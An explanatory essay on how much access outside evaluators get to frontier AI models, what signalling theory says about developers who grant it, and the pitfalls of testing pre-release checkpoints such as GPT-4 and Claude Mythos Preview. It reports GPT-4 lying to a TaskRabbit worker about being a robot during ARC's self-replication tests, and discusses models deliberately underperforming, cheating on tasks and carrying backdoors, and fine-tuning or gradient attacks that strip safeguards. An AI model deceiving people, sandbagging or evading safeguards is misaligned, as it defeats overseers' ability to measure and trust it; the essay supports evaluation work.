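# How Deeply Outside Evaluators Can Examine AI Models, and What That Shows About a Developer's Commitment to Safety

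## What outside evaluators can be given

External evaluation of an AI model is testing by people who do not work for the company that built it. It mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose systems (usually large language models) among the most capable yet built. Their developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, run their own safety tests and publish some of the results. They also let outsiders evaluate their models, on terms that each developer largely sets itself. Some outsiders get only the access any paying customer gets, while a few have read internal documents or questioned staff. These terms strongly affect what an evaluator can find, and because developers give something up when they offer generous terms, outsiders may also learn something about a developer from the terms it offers.

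Government institutes and nonprofits have had most of the deeper access. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models before release under voluntary agreements, and its mandate has centred on national security since 2025. Among the nonprofits, METR measures how substantial a task a model can complete, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. A few companies do similar work, such as Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google supported, describes the whole field as nascent.

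A developer knows its model far better than an outsider can, but readers of its reports cannot see what has been left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public reports seldom give the precise conditions of a test, and that nobody outside can tell whether the company softened or withheld an unwelcome finding. It adds that a careless developer can make much the same claims as a careful one while spending less, so customers and regulators cannot tell the two apart from the claims alone. Hurel and colleagues make a gentler criticism, that speed and commercial pressure produce blind spots even in developers with good intentions. Several of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, which stand to gain from wider access. That is a reason to discount their enthusiasm for audits, but it does not answer their point that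 outsiders cannot check developers' claims.

### From a customer's account to the developer's staff

The most limited form of access is the public API (application programming interface), through which any customer's software sends prompts to a model and gets text back. An evaluator who can only send inputs and read outputs has *black-box* access. This is still better than reading the developer's report because it provides evidence about the system itself. A tester can repeat a prompt a thousand times and see what users would see. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing on such grounds and treats it as the minimum for an informative audit, with fewer risks than deeper access. However, usage limits on the public API can keep the sample too small for firm statistics, and Brundage and colleagues report that overloaded providers sometimes switch to a weaker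 model without telling anyone.

A pre-release API gives evaluators much the same access as the public API, but before the model is released. If they find a dangerous capability, the developer still has time to delay the release or strengthen the model's protections.

Both kinds of API normally leave the model's *safeguards* in place, which are the training that makes it refuse harmful requests and the separate filters that block prompts or answers. A developer can switch off the filters, or supply a *helpful-only* version, which lacks the refusal training. Suppose an evaluator asks a model fifty questions about growing a dangerous virus. The ordinary version answers six correctly and refuses the other forty-four, scoring 12 per cent. The helpful-only version answers forty correctly. An evaluator who tested only the ordinary version might wrongly conclude that the model is weak at virology,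 when it scored low because it refused most of the questions.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of error a *false negative*, meaning that a dangerous capability exists but the test fails to detect it. Besides refusals, the error can come from a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts ahead of every conversation, which can steer a model away from a topic so that it looks ignorant. The error matters because refusals are easy to undo. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training, and anyone who does this gets the model with forty correct answers.

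A helpful-only model may still do badly for reasons other than inability. It may hold back, or find a correct solution and then submit a worse one. Current models write out working text before they answer, called the *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, and developers often show customers only a summary of it. The raw trace can reveal that the model found a right answer before giving a wrong one. Charnock and colleagues value traces as a way to tell refusals and apparent underperformance from a real limit on the model's ability. But Casper and colleagues note that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the reasoning behind those decisions, and the same doubt applies to traces. A trace that shows a model holding back is therefore better evidence than one that shows no sign of it.

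An evaluator with *fine-tuning* access can train a finished model further on chosen data. The evaluator can then remove the model's refusals directly, rather than trust that the developer removed them thoroughly, and can train the model towards the dangerous task to see whether it has a latent ability that prompting did not reveal. The results are most relevant to models that customers can fine-tune themselves and to what a thief could do with stolen weights.

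Output probabilities help with rare behaviour. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability and then drawing one token. A black-box tester sees only the draws. If a model produces a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, then 1,000 attempts will turn up nothing about 90 per cent of the time, since (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905. A tester who can see the probabilities can work out the chance of that answer directly, by multiplying the probability of each of its tokens given the tokens before it:

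P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The calculation covers one exact wording at a time. A harmful answer can be worded in many ways, so testers still need to sample, but they need fewer samples for the same precision.

Activations are the numbers inside the network as it processes an input. Casper and colleagues illustrate their use with sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's views. Suppose a tester suspects that a model treats conservatives and liberals differently. With only black-box access, the tester can try many conversations and, at best, report finding no difference. With access to activations, the tester can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably does not represent the user's politics in those conversations, and so is unlikely to be pandering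 to them. This is evidence that a failure is absent, which is hard to get from outputs. It is not proof, because a better classifier might succeed, and Casper and colleagues call the methods imperfect.

*White-box* access gives an evaluator full use of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), activations and gradients, while *grey-box* access gives a partial view of the internals. Gradients show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output, so an algorithm can use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. Some of these inputs look like gibberish to a person, and a search through plausible prompts would be very unlikely to find them. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were strings that researchers first built with white-box access to open models. They concede that some black-box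 attacks on language models are competitive, and much of their evidence for the advantage of gradients comes from image systems.

A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let an outside evaluator run any computation on them remotely, which Casper and colleagues call *de facto white-box* access. In their tally of techniques, this allows every test of the model that full white-box access allows and prevents only copying the weights. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not piloted white-box testing on a closed model as of January 2026.

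An evaluator with access to all of the flagship model's weights may still be unaware of models the developer hasn't disclosed. Developers run many models at once, including research models, variants for particular customers, and staff tools with wider permissions than the public product. Records of computing use can reveal an undisclosed training run. Decision logs and interviews can show whether the company followed its own release rules, or ran its internal tests the way it described them. Casper and colleagues call access to such material *outside-the-box* access. Evaluators had little of it at the start of 2026. The non-public access that Brundage and colleagues knew of in the leading pilots included limited documentation and a single staff interview.

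### Model, information and time

Charnock and colleagues split access into three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time. They do this because documents and interviews do not give an evaluator deeper access to the model itself. From these dimensions they build three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the one before. They intended the levels to fit the European Code of Practice's requirement for "appropriate" access.

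| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Pre-release API; saved versions from earlier in training; helpful-only versions; reasoning traces; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; choice of sampling method; output probabilities; the filters' responses | All activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards an objective that the evaluator defines; direct testing of the filters |
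| Information | System prompt; topics included in and excluded from training; the developer's assertions about its own test results; how the filters work and perform | How the developer ran its own tests; settings and tool connections of the deployed system | Full internal test reports and transcripts; make-up of the training data; safety-training data; rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No more than AL1 requires | More than 20 business days |

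Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as basic assurance, good for finding obvious vulnerabilities, but it requires more than evaluators have commonly been given. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a week or less, and according to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party evaluators work with the same access as ordinary users. The labels are also imprecise. AL1 officially comes with "minimal" information, but it includes the design and performance figures of the safety filters, which Charnock and colleagues elsewhere class as "substantial".

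Evaluators get less use from the other two dimensions when time is short. In three weeks or less, they can run their existing tests, but they usually cannot design new ones, build the software that lets a model work at its best on a task, or repeat a failed run. They will also leave most of a large set of internal reports unread. Access to output probabilities can make up for some of the lost time, because evaluators learn more from each sample. Other gaps cannot be filled this way. For example, a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) remains very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. Long evaluation periods also have a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model during testing.

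### Only roughly a ladder

Writers on access use the same colours for different things. The table shows where three of the schemes place particular permissions.

| Permission | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Reasoning traces | Not placed | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Helpful-only model | Not placed | Black-box | Outside-the-box |
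| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | White-box | Grey-box | Outside-the-box |
| Fine-tuning towards a custom objective | White-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
| Training data and documents | Outside-the-box | A separate dimension | Outside-the-box |

The classification of fine-tuning varies the most, and there is a case for each placement. It is white-box by technique because it changes the weights. But an evaluator can do it through an API without seeing the weights, and OpenAI sold a form of it to ordinary customers for GPT-3.5. Brundage and colleagues do not keep to one scheme even within their own paper, where the description of the lightest audit lists reasoning traces and raw output scores alongside "black-box API access". Hurel and colleagues count training data and development documentation as part of white-box access.

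An older scheme describes kinds of access without ranking them. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) built on the idea of *structured access*, which the researcher Toby Shevlane had defined as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user" that keeps the user from doing harm or copying the system. They asked how much access researchers need for their work and identified five kinds: sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting the model's internals, modifying them, and "meta" access to training data and other background. They reviewed published research and interviewed researchers, and found that sampling alone, preferably after fine-tuning, was enough for many evaluations of that time but might not be enough for similar evaluations of later models. Research on how models work internally needed far more access.

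Brundage and colleagues also rank audits by how far a sceptical outsider can rely on the conclusion. At AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), an auditor spends a few weeks or months with an API and some documents, and takes the company's statements largely at face value. AAL-2 takes months at least and adds a partial view of the internals, extensive documents and interviews across several departments. AAL-3 means years of white-box access with authority to examine anything, and AAL-4 aims to catch deliberate deception. They judged AAL-1 to be the highest level practised in January 2026 and AAL-4 to be not yet feasible. Access to the model and access to the organisation rise together on this scale, which makes sense if the worry is that a company wants to hide something, because it could hide it wherever the auditor may not look.

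Levels of access can thus be ranked only at the low end. An evaluator with a pre-release model and no filters can learn nearly everything the public API would have shown, and more. Beyond that, permissions differ in kind. One evaluator may fine-tune a model without seeing its activations, while another reads incident reports but has only a plain API, and which of them is better placed depends on the question. Access to the model's internals matters most when looking for a hidden backdoor, and access to records matters most when looking for an undisclosed internal model. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's announcement of "grey-box access" until the developer lists the permissions. Casper and colleagues ask for that disclosure with every audit, because a result of "no dangerous capability found" means something different under each set of permissions.

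## When granting access separates committed from uncommitted developers

A developer may open its models to outside evaluators because it intends to keep its safety promises, or because doing so requires little sacrifice and looks good. In this section, a developer is *committed* if it would make real sacrifices to keep those promises, and *uncommitted* otherwise. Outsiders cannot observe commitment, but they can often see what access a developer grants. The economics of signalling describes when they can infer commitment from access.

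### Why the cost has to differ

Employers often cannot tell how productive an applicant will be until well after hiring. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what they could learn from an applicant's education, even if education did not make people more productive. In his example, some applicants do work worth 1 to the employer and others do work worth 2. A unit of education costs the weaker applicants 1, counting effort as well as money, and costs the stronger ones 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* raises anyone's wage by 1, but it costs a weaker applicant y* and a stronger one y*/2. If y* is between 1 and 2, the cost exceeds the raise for weaker applicants but not for stronger ones. Only the stronger applicants then get the education, so employers are right to pay them more.

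This works only because education is a greater burden for weaker applicants. If the burden were the same for everyone, both groups would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from that choice, however heavy the burden was. The same goes for outside testing. If testing cost every developer $50 million, the developers that paid would be those that had $50 million to spare or expected the most from good publicity, so outsiders couldn't tell from the payment which developers were committed to safety.

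A difference in cost is necessary for education to separate stronger applicants from weaker ones, but it is not sufficient. Spence supposes that applicants can buy only one unit of education or three. One unit costs too little to deter the weaker applicants, and three cost the stronger ones more than they would gain, so employers again learn nothing from an applicant's education. He also describes a market in which everyone gets the same education because employers assume that anyone without it is a weaker applicant. This requirement can last indefinitely, even though employers learn nothing from it about the people who meet it.

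### A model of access

A simple model applies Spence's condition to AI developers. At depth of access *d*, a developer of type *t* pays

cost = k(d) + q_t(d) × L

Here k is the *shared cost*, such as staff time and security, which any developer would have to pay. The *exposure cost* is q × L, where q is the chance that evaluators find something damaging and L is the developer's loss if they report it. An uncommitted developer has a higher q because it has more to hide, for instance a safety test that it skipped or an internal model that it used against its own rules. Finally, B is what a developer gains if outsiders believe it is committed, perhaps in customers, recruits or lighter regulation. A developer grants access when the cost is below B, so access at depth *d* *separates* the two types if

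k(d) + q_committed(d) × L < B < k(d) + q_uncommitted(d) × L

Both types grant the access if B is above both costs, and neither does if B is below both. In either case the types *pool*, so outsiders cannot tell them apart.

The next table uses invented numbers, with B = 100 and L = 200. Employee-level access means that outside evaluators can use internal tools, read internal documents and consult staff much as the developer's own risk researchers do.

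| Depth of access | Shared cost k | q, committed | q, uncommitted | Total cost, committed | Total cost, uncommitted | Who grants it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 6 | 12 | Both |
| Reasoning traces | 10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 30 | 70 | Both |
| Employee-level | 40 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 70 | 160 | Only the committed |
| Handing over the weights | 120 | any | any | 120 or more | 120 or more | Neither |

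In this case, only employee-level access separates committed from uncommitted developers. An uncommitted developer can let evaluators prompt its model with little risk, because prompts seldom reveal that it skipped a test or broke an internal rule. Employee-level access makes embarrassment much more likely, because evaluators can then read the developer's records and question its staff.

The two types' costs differ by (q_uncommitted − q_committed) × L, because the shared cost cancels out. The difference is 6 for the API, 40 for traces and 90 for employee-level access. Employee-level access therefore separates the types for any B between 70 and 160, while API access does so only if B is between 6 and 12. A higher shared cost moves this range upwards without widening it. For example, both types refuse to hand over the weights because a thief could copy them once they leave the developer's premises,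 and that danger has little to do with commitment. Secure hardware that let evaluators use the weights without copying them would lower k and might change that decision.

Spence's problem with lumpy signals also arises here. If B were 20, both types of developer would grant API access and neither would show its reasoning traces, so nothing on the list would distinguish them.

The model predicts what committed and uncommitted developers would each do if outsiders treated access as proof of commitment. If both would grant it, outsiders are wrong to treat it as proof, and they may eventually stop giving developers credit for it. Developers may keep granting it because by then a refusal would look bad. Testing through a pre-release API could easily become this kind of requirement.

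### Vetoes and public pressure

Suppose the contract for employee-level access lets the developer veto publication. A damaging finding may still leak or cause trouble with the board, but the expected loss falls from 200 to 20. The committed developer's cost drops to 40 + 0.15 × 20 = 43, and the uncommitted developer's to 40 + 0.60 × 20 = 52. Both are well below 100, so both types grant access. The evaluators see the same things they would have seen without the veto, but outsiders can no longer infer which type the developer is from its decision to grant access. Publication terms, which vary considerably between real arrangements, therefore matter to the signal as much as the depth of access does.

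With the other numbers unchanged, employee-level access separates the types only when the loss L is between 100 and 400. Above 400, even the committed developer refuses, since 0.15 × 400 + 40 = 100. If newspapers and regulators treat every reported flaw as a scandal, they may deter developers that would otherwise have granted access.

Public pressure can raise B. If customers and governments come to expect employee-level access and B rises to 170, it will exceed the uncommitted developer's 160, and both types will grant that access. Milder pressure already exists. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 called on AI companies to submit their models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Lobbying had reportedly cut the period from 90 days. Complying keeps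 a company on better terms with its government whether or not it is committed to safety, so compliance reveals little about its commitment.

This is a reason to be careful about treating access as a signal of commitment, but a poor reason to oppose the pressure. Evaluators who gain access because of the pressure can still find dangerous capabilities, which is useful whatever the developer's motives. Deeper access may also still separate the two types of developer. Suppose that handing over the weights carries the same chances of a damaging find as employee-level access, 0.15 for the committed developer and 0.60 for the uncommitted one. The total expected loss is then 150 for the committed developer and 240 for the uncommitted one, so at B = 170 only the committed developer would hand over the weights.

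Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, described the general problem earlier. She applies signalling theory to anything an AI developer does that others might read as a sign of good conduct, including ethics principles, scores on fairness measures and agreement to independent audits. Such signs tend to lose their meaning once people reward them, in line with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If developers get credit for being "externally tested", they have a reason to choose the least demanding testing that fits the description.

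Rosenstock also thinks that ethical statements alone are not evidence of intent. She recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake, which she treats as another way of describing costly signals. Her biological example is a gazelle's high leap when it sees a predator, which a slow gazelle can't imitate. Some harmless frogs, by contrast, have the bright colours of poisonous ones. In the model, API access is closer to the frogs' colouring, since an uncommitted developer can copy it at a cost of 12.

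### What a refusal reveals

Outsiders also draw conclusions when a developer withholds access. The theory of verifiable disclosure supports the harsh conclusion that a seller who stays silent has something bad to hide. Milgrom (1981) proved a version of this result in *Good News and Bad News* and credited the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

Suppose that five developers each know their model's score on a safety test, and that the scores are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. A developer may keep its score secret but cannot lie about it, because outsiders can check any score it publishes. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume each model scored the average, 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 do better by publishing. The three silent developers now average 40, so the one with 60 publishes too. That leaves an average of 30, so the developer with 40 publishes. The developer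 with 20 gains nothing by publishing, but outsiders can now infer its score from its silence.

Milgrom's result depends on communication costing nothing and on the buyer being able to detect any withholding. Suppose publishing a score costs a developer the equivalent of 25 points. The developer with 100 still publishes. So does the one with 80, because it nets 55 by publishing and would get only 50, the average of the remaining four, by staying silent. The developer with 60 would net only 35 by publishing, so it stays silent with the two below it and gets 40, the average of the three. No one else publishes, so a middling developer and a poor one behave identically.

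Deep access has this kind of cost, so a refusal to grant it is ambiguous. In the example, handing over the weights costs even a blameless developer 120, and outsiders should think no worse of one that declines. Refusing low-cost access is more informative. With B = 100 and a shared cost of 2, a developer would refuse API testing only if it thought the chance of a damaging finding was above 49 per cent, or if it had a reason that the example leaves out.

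The condition about detection also fails for readers of safety reports and for evaluators, who may not know which documents to ask for. Milgrom considers a related case in which the buyer can absorb only some of the seller's facts. In the equilibrium he describes, the seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. An evaluator with three weeks and documents the developer picked should probably make a similar assumption.

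Granting access also differs from disclosure. Milgrom's seller knows the facts and chooses which to reveal, whereas a developer that admits evaluators agrees to exposure before anyone knows what they will find. A refusal may therefore reflect uncertainty about the results more than known problems.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea of costly signals to governments and companies working on AI. Its four kinds of signal come from the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which sorted signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. The table adds an example of each kind from outside testing.

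| Kind | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example from outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays nothing | A public promise to admit evaluators before every release |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Money spent on a one-off test |
| Instalment costs | Later, often repeatedly | None | Staff time and computing for evaluators, month after month |
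| Reducible costs | At once | The sender recovers some of the cost | Organising internal records for outsiders, which makes each later review cheaper |

Sunk and instalment costs mostly belong to k, the part of the cost that any developer would pay, whether or not it is committed to safety. A large testing budget is therefore weak evidence of commitment unless the testing also puts the developer at risk of being found out.

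One advantage of instalments is that exposure accumulates. Suppose evaluators who stay inside a company have a 2 per cent chance each month of finding something damaging at a committed developer and a 10 per cent chance at an uncommitted one. Over twelve months, the chance of finding something at least once is 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22 per cent, for the committed developer and 1 − 0.90^12, or about 72 per cent, for the uncommitted one. But a developer that can end the arrangement at any time can leave before the risk builds up. Quek notes that a sender may stop the instalments, and that such a signal may then need a way to tie the sender's hands. A fixed term or a dated public promise would do that for access.

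Tying hands has the opposite weakness, because a developer can easily promise to hold back a dangerous model and faces no consequences for breaking that promise if nobody finds out. Evaluators with access to records can find out, so deep access makes a developer's other safety promises more believable, even if the access is a weak signal by itself.

A case study of language model releases in CSET's report describes Anthropic's delay of its Claude chatbot, until another company had released a similarly capable product, as a signal that worked through instalment costs. Delaying costs a company much more if its product is finished, so observers need to know whether it was before drawing any conclusion, and outsiders lack that information. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

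Quek tested whether observers respond to signals as the theory predicts. He gave 1,707 American adults a scenario in which one country threatens another with war over territory, and told them that the threat had cost the sender 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Each participant saw only one kind of cost. Sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made the threat more credible only at 10, whereas reducible costs also did so at 2. Customers and regulators judging an AI company may react differently from people reading about two unnamed countries. If they react similarly, though, small gestures of openness will add little to a developer's credibility unless they also make its promises less costly to keep.

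### What the model leaves out

The most serious objection is to the model's assumption that a committed developer expects evaluators to find less. Such a developer may know its models poorly, or may know them well enough to expect trouble. Suppose it puts q, the chance of a damaging find, at 0.35. Employee-level access would then have an expected cost of 40 + 0.35 × 200 = 110, and it would refuse. A careless developer that had never looked for problems might put q at 0.20, expect a cost of 80, and let the evaluators in. Anyone who treated access as a sign of commitment would then mistake the careless developer for the committed one.

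A partial reply is that L may also depend on commitment. A developer that already intends to fix whatever evaluators find, and to delay a release if necessary, loses less from a bad report than one that planned to do neither. If the committed developer's loss is 140 instead of 200, its cost falls to 89 and it grants access despite the higher risk. This reply is limited because uncommitted developers also benefit from free testing, since fixing a flaw before customers encounter it is good business. Spence similarly argues that if education is very productive relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal.

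B also differs between firms. A company that sells to hospitals or governments may gain far more from a reputation for safety than one that sells a chatbot to the public, and it may grant access for that reason alone. Suppose that B is spread evenly between 40 and 200 among developers of both types. A committed developer loses 70 by granting employee-level access, so about 81 per cent of committed developers grant it. An uncommitted developer loses 160, so 25 per cent of those do. An outsider who began at even odds should be about 76 per cent confident of commitment if the developer grants access, and about 20 per cent confident if it refuses. If developers could veto publication, nearly all of either type would grant access, and seeing it would raise the outsider's confidence only from 50 to 51 per cent. On these more realistic assumptions, access is never proof of commitment, but it is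 evidence, and its strength depends on the terms of access.

Commitment is also a matter of degree. Spence points out that his argument does not need exactly two groups, and neither does this model. If developers' values of q span the full range, those with q below (B − k)/L grant access. For employee-level access, that threshold is (100 − 40)/200, or 0.30. Outsiders who see a developer grant this access learn that it put its chance of a damaging find below 30 per cent, but not how far below. They also learn little about promises that the evaluators did not examine. A company might be willing to delay a release over biological weapons and still ignore its own rules on internal use.

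Finally, a developer can change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty it describes is *type shift*. In the usual signaling models, the sender's character is fixed, but governments change their leaders and leaders change their minds. Another is *power shift*. If the prize is large enough, an aggressive state will make any number of sacrifices to reassure its rivals, then wait until it is powerful enough to disregard those reassurances. Both difficulties apply to companies, which replace executives, run short of money, and may expect a future model to be worth more than everything they have sold so far. A developer that admitted evaluators last year showed what it was willing to risk then, when it had less to gain from shutting them out.

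## Testing a version that is not the one released: GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview

Developers usually keep training a model until shortly before they release it. Outside evaluators who start early therefore test a *checkpoint*, a version saved during training. The released model may be more capable, have stronger safeguards, or both. If much changed in between, the test results may not hold for the released model, and outsiders seldom learn how much changed.

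### ARC's tests of GPT-4

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave several early versions to ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that later became METR. The team wanted to know whether the model could copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without human help. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the team connected the model to a simple program that executed its code. The team then gave the model tasks such as running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding its traces. In one test, the model tried to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, by messaging a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

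ARC Evals found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. But OpenAI had not let the team fine-tune the model or given it the final version, which could handle longer inputs and was sometimes better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. It wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, which might have improved the model's performance on the tasks, before anyone could reliably judge the launched model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI described this as a next step and launched the model without waiting for it.

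METR has since asked people not to call this work an audit. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so it had no right to tell anyone outside the company what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would influence the release.

Such testing did not soon become routine. ARC Evals also tested Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, but a year later there was no public sign that it had received special access to any model since. In mid-2024, the main recent public example was Google DeepMind, which had shared a model with UK AISI and let outside groups test a February checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks. Developers did hire outside red-teamers, experts who try by hand to make a model misbehave. But a red-teamer might spend ten hours on a model, while a specialist evaluator brings tests that took thousands of hours to build.

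### How a checkpoint misleads

Training after the checkpoint usually makes a model more capable, so evaluators who test only the checkpoint will usually underestimate the released model. The final GPT-4, for example, could take longer inputs and was better at solving problems than the version evaluators had tested.

Safety training can have the opposite effect on a score. OpenAI published replies from an early version of GPT-4 beside replies from the launch version. When asked for a Facebook comment to persuade someone to join al-Qaeda, the early version wrote three and the launch version declined. Someone who tested only the early version would have overestimated how readily the public product helped with propaganda. But the launch version could probably still write such comments. Because a little further training can undo refusals, the early replies are the better guide to what a determined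 attacker could get. An evaluator also can't assume that the launch version will refuse everything harmful. When OpenAI asked it for a program to calculate attractiveness from gender and race, it added a caveat and then wrote the program.

Training also changes how a model behaves when nobody asks it for anything harmful. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 per cent of runs, while Mythos 5.1, released less than three months later, did so in about 30 per cent. These were separate releases, and Anthropic cautioned that the simulations do not predict real-world behaviour. Still, an evaluator who had tested only Mythos 5 would have had a poor idea of how Mythos 5.1 acted in the same test.

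Even with the weights fixed, a developer can change what a model does at launch by giving it new tools, a different system prompt or more computing time. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) warns that results for the production model "may vary slightly" depending on factors like the system prompt and the final parameters. The American and British government institutes had tested "a version of" o1 before its release, but OpenAI left their results out of the card, so readers could not use them to check whether the variation was slight.

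These changes can also offset one another. Suppose a checkpoint completes 20 of 100 hacking tasks. By release the model can complete 45, but it has learned to refuse 30 of those, so it scores 15. Anyone who removes the refusals then has a model that can complete more than twice as many tasks as the one the evaluators tested, even though a retest of the public product would make their figure of 20 look slightly too high.

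### Two results for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, to find and fix weaknesses in important software. UK AISI tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had completed it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this does not necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck in the simulation's ordinary IT sections.

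Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do.

Anthropic's partners had been using the newer checkpoint since 7 April, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If so, AISI's first published figures were for a weaker model than the one already in use. Readers could not have known this at the time, because AISI's first post called the model simply Claude Mythos Preview.

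One clean success in ten runs is enough to show that a model can do something, but ten runs give only a rough idea of how often it succeeds. With 3 successes in 10, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent, and with 6 in 10 it runs from about 26 to 88 per cent. If the two checkpoints were equally good and the nine successes on The Last Ones fell at random among the twenty runs, one checkpoint would still beat the other by three or more successes about 37 per cent of the time. An evaluator would need about 40 runs of each version to reliably tell a true rate of 30 per cent from one of 60 per cent. That would be expensive, because AISI let the model use up to 100 million tokens in a single run.

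A few failed attempts are also weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 26 per cent. The May result on Cooling Tower shows that the newer checkpoint could finish the attack, but it does not rule out that the older one could too.

Other test results make it more likely that the improvement is real. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known software flaw. It found that the April version was much stronger than the early one and about seven months ahead of the trend among leading models, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. The early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was two or three months ahead of the trend. Some commentators had argued that Mythos Preview was no great advance on GPT-5.5, and Epoch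 AI traces part of the disagreement to scores from the early version. The commentators had read those scores correctly, but Anthropic's partners were not using that version.

METR's best-known figure for the model has the same limitation. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model should complete half the time. It tested an early version of Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The April version may well have a longer horizon, but better hacking does not guarantee better software engineering, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable in any case. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does label the entry "early",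 so readers can see which version was tested.

### What a fixed release date does to testing

Evaluators often get very little time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 earlier that year, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under the European Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Even METR's standard time-horizon measurement typically takes one to two weeks or longer. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, but its staff must first set up access and learn how the model behaves, often have to restart runs, and afterwards check for cases where the model cheated.

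If the release date is fixed, evaluators can get more time only by accepting an older version. Suppose a developer finishes a model five business days before release, but its evaluators need twenty. The evaluators must start at least fifteen business days before the model is finished, while it is still being trained. To give them enough time with the finished model, the developer would have to delay the release by three weeks or stop training three weeks sooner, and either could be expensive when competitors are close behind.

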